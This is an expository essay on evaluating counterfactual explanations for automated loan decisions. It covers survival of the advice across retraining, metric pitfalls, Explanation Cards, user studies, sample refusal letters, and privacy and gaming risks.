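For p = 0.94 and n = 200, this is (0.950 ± 0.034) / 1.019, or about 90% to 97%. If the bank requires 95% survival, the test can't show whether the method meets that requirement. Narrowing the interval to about ±1 percentage point would take about 2,200 applicants. Even if all 200 counterfactuals had survived, the interval would still include failure rates of up to 1.9%, which is more than 900 letters a year for a bank that sends 50,000.

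The interval for a group is narrow only if the group is large. For the 40 people under 30, it runs from 71% to 93%, and for the other 160, from 92% to 98%. A related calculation gives an interval of 2 to 25 percentage points for the gap between the two groups. The bank has good reason to think its advice fails younger applicants more often, but it doesn't know whether the difference is trivial or serious. It should collect more cases before deciding that the method is fair enough.

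These intervals describe only the uncertainty that comes from sampling applicants. They don't cover the next retraining, because the engineer tested all 200 counterfactuals on the same new model. If that model's threshold barely moved, nearly everyone's advice would have survived together. Testing 2,000 more applicants on it would then give a precise figure for an unusual retraining. The engineer can measure how much survival varies between retrainings only by testing more retrained models.

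An average over retrainings can hide a bad one. Suppose survival is 97% in nine retrainings and 67% in the tenth. The average is 94%, the same as in the example, but after the tenth retraining a third of the people who followed the advice would be refused. Averages over applicants can hide extremes too. If the target balance shifts by $100 for 95 people and by $10,000 for five, the average shift is $595, though nobody's target shifts by that amount. The document should give the worst retraining and the extremes among applicants as well as the middle. It also helps to read the ten worst cases in full, because a stray pocket of approvals is much easier to recognise in an application than in a percentage.

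### Why each metric needs its own caveats

The XAI Evaluation Card's field for gaming risk is useful for all of these figures. A search can improve its survival rate by recommending much larger changes to everyone, or by returning no answer for people near an unstable part of the boundary. It can get a perfect plausibility score by always returning a real past customer, who may be far from the applicant and whose data the bank shouldn't disclose. It can reduce the average distance by finding more stray pockets. An engineer who adjusts the settings to improve one number can cause any of these problems by accident. Survival should therefore be reported with distance and the answer rate, and plausibility with distance.

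Gipiškis and Kurasova's own example shows how easily a metric can mislead. Deletion AUC tests an explanation of an image by masking the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how the model's confidence falls. An explanation could score well only because masking those pixels makes the image look so unnatural that the model fails. The completed card warns of this, but describes the resulting score as "high". In the usual version of the test, a lower score is better, because a good explanation makes confidence fall quickly and leaves a small area under the curve. The template has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better, and a document about counterfactuals should state this for every score it reports.

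A test can also fail to create the change it is supposed to measure. The standard test of whether saliency maps respond to changes in a model replaces some of the model's layers with random values. One of the people Boggust and colleagues interviewed doubted this test. If a layer was redundant, the model works as before, and an explanation that correctly stays the same fails the test. Survival tests can instead be too easy to pass, because almost any advice survives if the retrained models hardly differ from the original. The engineer should report how many ordinary predictions changed between the models, so that readers can tell whether the test was demanding.

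The XAI Evaluation Card has a field for recording which metric takes priority when metrics disagree, and why. For letters to applicants, feasibility and survival should normally matter more than a small distance. For engineers looking for faults, the closest counterfactual is useful even if it is absurd. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks for their four criteria, because the right level depends on the use. The bank has to set its own and should write them down before it sees the results. Otherwise it can choose metrics and limits that its method passes.

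## What the person affected should be told

Suppose the engineers' document shows that 75% of the bank's counterfactuals still work after a 5% fall in income. A refused applicant can't tell from that figure whether the advice in her own letter would still work if her income fell by that much. The bank can run the same test on her counterfactual and put the result in the letter.

Other figures can't be turned into facts about her in this way. Even if 94% of the bank's advice was still valid after the last retraining, nobody knows whether hers will be valid after the next one. The bank could give her the percentage, but she would still bear the risk of losing two years of saving. If the bank promises to honour the advice until a certain date, she doesn't need the percentage.

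### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose attaching an Explanation Card to each explanation, a short text on when the explanation holds and what a reader can and can't conclude from it. They want the provider, who can examine the model, to work this out instead of the reader. The provider establishes how the model behaves around the explanation, for example by finding a range of values that the model always approves, and then puts the result into plain language. Günther and colleagues offer no universal card, because a loan applicant and a doctor need different information.

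The main example is a decision tree trained on South German credit records, with amounts in German marks (DM). DiCE first finds a counterfactual. A program then follows the counterfactual's path down the tree and records the limit at each split, such as savings above 100 DM. These limits define the approved leaf, which gives the two boxes described earlier, one around the counterfactual and one around the applicant.

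Software can turn the limits into sentences fairly mechanically by filling in a text template for each applicant. On the paper's two counterfactual cards, a lower limit becomes "at least" or "above", and an upper limit becomes a warning not to go further. The cards also list features that make no difference.

The first of the South German card's four short paragraphs says that the system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and advises her to open a savings account and increase her savings to 100 DM. A counterfactual doesn't justify the word "because", since the smallest change that would get the loan approved need not involve the main reason for the refusal.

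The second paragraph limits the advice to cases where she doesn't open a checking account and her savings are above 100 DM. An applicant who saves exactly 100 DM has followed the advice but is on the edge of the guaranteed range, so a slightly higher target would be safer. Opening a checking account wouldn't necessarily lead to a refusal, because the neighbouring leaf of the tree may also lead to approval. The paragraph also lists her housing and any other credits as having no influence. If this comes from the leaf, it applies only to applicants like her, and the tree may still use housing for others.

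According to the third paragraph, other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, may alter the decision. This is the vaguest part of the card. The program can identify which features have limits in this leaf, so the bank could be more specific, for example by telling an applicant who is expecting a baby whether that could affect the decision.

According to the card's last paragraph, similar applicants get the same decision and advice if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings of less than 100 DM. The card doesn't mention age anywhere else. If the approved leaf has the same age limit, the advice could stop being valid when the applicant turns 26.5. The researchers restricted part of their analysis to features a person might change, which could explain the omission, but age is the one feature certain to change while she saves.

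On the second card, a system has predicted that someone will have a low income. The advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice holds for anyone who works at least 32 hours, but only if their education doesn't go beyond a master's degree. A reader who assumed a doctorate would be better could be wrong, and a plain counterfactual would not have included this limit.

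Other methods can find such boxes for random forests. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues use one called FACET in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024). FACET guarantees that the forest approves every application in the box. They point out that two other range-based methods, LORE and LEWIS, give no such guarantee. A bank that uses LORE or LEWIS shouldn't tell applicants that every value in the range will lead to approval.

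### Do people understand ranges better?

Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether their cards prevent misreadings. There is some evidence about one element, giving people a range of values instead of a single point.

VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 people in the United States refused loan applications with explanations. About half saw explanations that gave single values, such as an income of $854, and the rest saw explanations that gave ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. Everyone answered 12 questions about which change would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which small change would turn an approval back into a refusal.

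| Measure | Highest possible score | Ranges | Single points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 12 | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Self-rated understanding | 25 | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Confident predictions | 4 | 2.17 | 1.31 |

People's comments help explain the difference. Of the 125 people who saw single points, 45 judged an application by how close it seemed to the point, which is unreliable because a nearby application can be refused and a distant one approved. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 checked whether an application's values fell inside the ranges.

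Part of the gap comes from the questions, many of which were about information that the ranges contain and the points lack. The results are therefore weak evidence that ranges give people a deeper understanding of a model. But they show that people without technical training can read a range and apply it correctly, which an Explanation Card depends on. Trust also rose, although the model was the same for everyone.

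The effects were more modest in the 236-person house price experiment by Röber and colleagues, described earlier. Each participant saw one type of explanation, chosen at random, or none. Ranges led to smaller errors and more reliance on the AI, but only compared with no explanation, and they didn't help people predict the AI's output. The effect on reliance disappeared for houses where the researchers had hidden three of the ten features.

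The researchers measured trust by how often people chose the AI's estimate over their own for 30 houses. Good estimates improved people's chances of winning a £50 gift card. Measuring choices is more informative than asking people whether they trust the AI, but because the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, they can't tell whether the extra trust was justified.

Each of their ranges covered a tenth of the feature's full range, and the program searched for the nearest place where a box of that size would fit. An Explanation Card instead reports how much room there is around a particular counterfactual, which may be almost none.

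### A letter for the simple model

Under the bank's original rule, the applicant could receive a letter like this:

> We refused your application because the score from our automated system was too low. The system used only your yearly income ($50,000) and your account balance ($4,000). Compared with our average approved borrower, your income lowered your score more than your balance did. At your present income, you need a balance of at least $14,000 to qualify. If your balance is $15,000 or more, we will approve the loan even if your income falls to $48,000. You could also qualify with an income of $70,000 and your present balance, or with an income of $60,000 and a balance of $9,000. We promise to honor these terms for three years from the date of this letter, even if we change our system. This letter does not tell you whether you can afford the loan or what another lender would decide.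 If either figure we used is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can call the number below, and a loan officer who can change the decision will review it.

The letter gives two balances because the smaller one leaves no room for a fall in income. The promise lasts three years because she would need just over two to save $11,000 at $5,000 a year. A bank that won't make such a promise should write "This is not a promise" in the same place, and say when it expects to update its model and how much of its earlier advice was still correct after the last update.

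The letter gives her income and balance so she can spot a wrong entry. It also ranks the two reasons, because she might otherwise assume the feature she is told to change counted most against her.

The other routes are included because the bank doesn't know her circumstances, and Choudhury and colleagues found that people disagree widely about which changes are hard. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested what happens when advice ignores such circumstances. In the first experiment, 100 people acted as career counsellors for students whom a company had refused an internship. They chose courses that would let each student reapply successfully as soon as possible. The explanation was either a counterfactual or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills. Neither accounted for the course timetable.

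The students' new applications succeeded about equally often, 78.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. But when the timetable made the suggested courses slow to complete, successful students needed an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes, within a possible range of two to three. Most students followed the counterfactual closely, even when a quicker route existed. In a later experiment, more applications succeeded with two counterfactuals than with reason codes, but the successful ones still took longer when the suggested courses were slow to complete.

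Even so, 74% of participants in the first experiment preferred the counterfactual. A bank that chose its letter by asking applicants which one they liked would probably leave out the reasons. The experiment suggests giving both the reasons and the counterfactual, along with more than one way to get a different decision.

### When to withhold the advice

Günther and colleagues want the card to show when the stable region is tiny. But their worked examples of cards that warn against an interpretation are all for SHAP, so a bank has to write its own for counterfactuals.

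It first has to decide what counts as too small. A sensible test is whether ordinary events would take the applicant out of the region before she could reapply. The pocket in the flexible model fails this test, since a 1% raise would take her out of it. The bank should therefore not advise her to save $500, but it shouldn't hide what it found either:

> Our automated system refused your application based on a yearly income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The smallest change we found that would have led to approval was an extra $500 in your account, but with an extra $1,500, the system would have refused you again. We have no evidence that this difference has anything to do with repaying a loan, and we think it is a fault in the system. We are not giving you a savings target because we do not have one that we trust, and we advise against changing your savings because of this letter.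 We have stopped using the system for applications like yours. A loan officer will make a new decision within 30 days and explain the reasons to you, but we cannot promise approval. If either figure is wrong, or you want the loan officer to consider anything else, you can call the number below.

The flexible model would also approve her with $15,000, and that advice is stable. The letter leaves it out because the bank is about to repair the model, which may change the amount required. A bank willing to approve her with $15,000 regardless of the new model's output could include it.

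Advice should also be withheld if it calls for a change that nobody could make, or sets a target that will probably no longer hold after the model is retrained next month. The applicant should be told which problem applies to her and should still get the reasons for the refusal. If no possible change would help, she can stop trying and ask for a review.

A bank that may withhold unreliable advice could abuse this option by calling advice unreliable when it is merely inconvenient, for example because it involves the applicant's sex. The bank should therefore set its criteria for reliability before it sees the results, and record how often it withholds advice and from whom.

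### Will anyone read it?

The first letter is many times longer than the single sentence about a $14,000 balance, and some applicants will skip most of it. But cutting it to a sentence is also risky, because in the 316-person experiment described earlier, most people given a brief note still drew conclusions that the explanation didn't support.

Presentation can reduce the effort. In the study by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who read explanations as text took 8.2 minutes to answer the 12 questions, while those who saw the same information on number lines took 6.0. Their understanding didn't differ significantly. A bank could show the safe range for the balance as a bar with the applicant's current balance marked on it. It could also move the details of the review process to a second page, but it should keep the target, its limits and the promise together, since missing one of them could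 cost her money.

The researchers also found that 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the system recommended particular values, especially when the advice was to ask for a larger loan. A few suspected the lender of being "predatory" or "sketchy". If the advice is surprising, the letter should include a sentence explaining why it was given. If the bank can't write that sentence, it should check the model before it sends anything.

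### Trade secrets and personal data

Outsiders can also use a precise letter to learn about the model. As noted earlier, two counterfactuals are enough to reveal the bank's linear rule. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one exact counterfactual is enough to reconstruct any linear model if the search uses Euclidean distance. If the search measures distance by adding up absolute changes instead, the number of counterfactuals that guarantees a full reconstruction grows with the number of features, and a built-in safety margin doubles the number of queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows how an outsider with enough access can also use closest counterfactuals to copy a tree ensemble, which is a more complex model.

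A stability region can reveal more about the model than a single point, because it gives the model's output for every application inside it. The bank can limit this by rounding the region inwards. Suppose the model approves everyone with an income above $49,000 and a balance above $14,500. The bank could promise approval to applicants with an income of at least $50,000 and a balance of at least $15,000. The promise would still be true and the exact limits would stay hidden, but the applicant might save $500 more than she needs to. The bank can also send explanations only to people it has refused, instead of offering a public tool that answers unlimited questions. The GDPR ruling shows that it can't just declare the model a secret and send nothing.

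Counterfactuals can also expose personal data from the records used to train the model, and the people in those records never agreed to appear in someone else's letter. Some methods return a real past customer as the counterfactual, and even invented counterfactuals can carry traces of the training data. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider with a collection of counterfactuals, but no access to the model, could tell whose records were in the training data. They scored each attack by how often it rated a random person from the training data above a random person who wasn't in it, so guessing would score 0.5.

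On three datasets with 10,000 or more people, the combined attack scored between 0.49 and 0.53. On COMPAS, which has about 6,000, it scored between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the counterfactual method. These attacks used over a thousand counterfactuals at once, while an applicant gets only one letter, so the risk to a large bank's customers seems small. The risk is more serious for a small clinic's patients, because just being in the data could reveal a diagnosis.

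Babaei and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. Noise in the letter could make the advice false. The bank would therefore have to check the final figures against the model, or add the noise during training instead. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that privacy-preserving training doesn't necessarily make explanations worse.

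*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the research, notes that giving people several different explanations helps them understand a system but also leaks more information. Naming two or three well-chosen routes in each letter is a reasonable compromise, and the bank can give the full region to an auditor or regulator.

### Gaming

Some explanations help people cheat. Martens and colleagues describe a credit card company that explains why it flagged a payment as fraud, for example because the amount was round. Fraudsters then avoid round amounts. Such a company has good reason to say less, because fraudsters can easily change the amount.

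A loan applicant would find it harder to fake her income if the bank checks it with her employer. She could still borrow $10,000 from her brother for a week to raise her balance, and a letter that gives an exact target makes this easier to plan. But a vaguer letter would also leave honest applicants without a target. The bank could instead base its decision on the average balance over the past six months, and tell applicants that it does. Her brother's loan would then raise the average by less than $400, but someone who saved steadily would reach the target about three months later than if the bank used the current balance.
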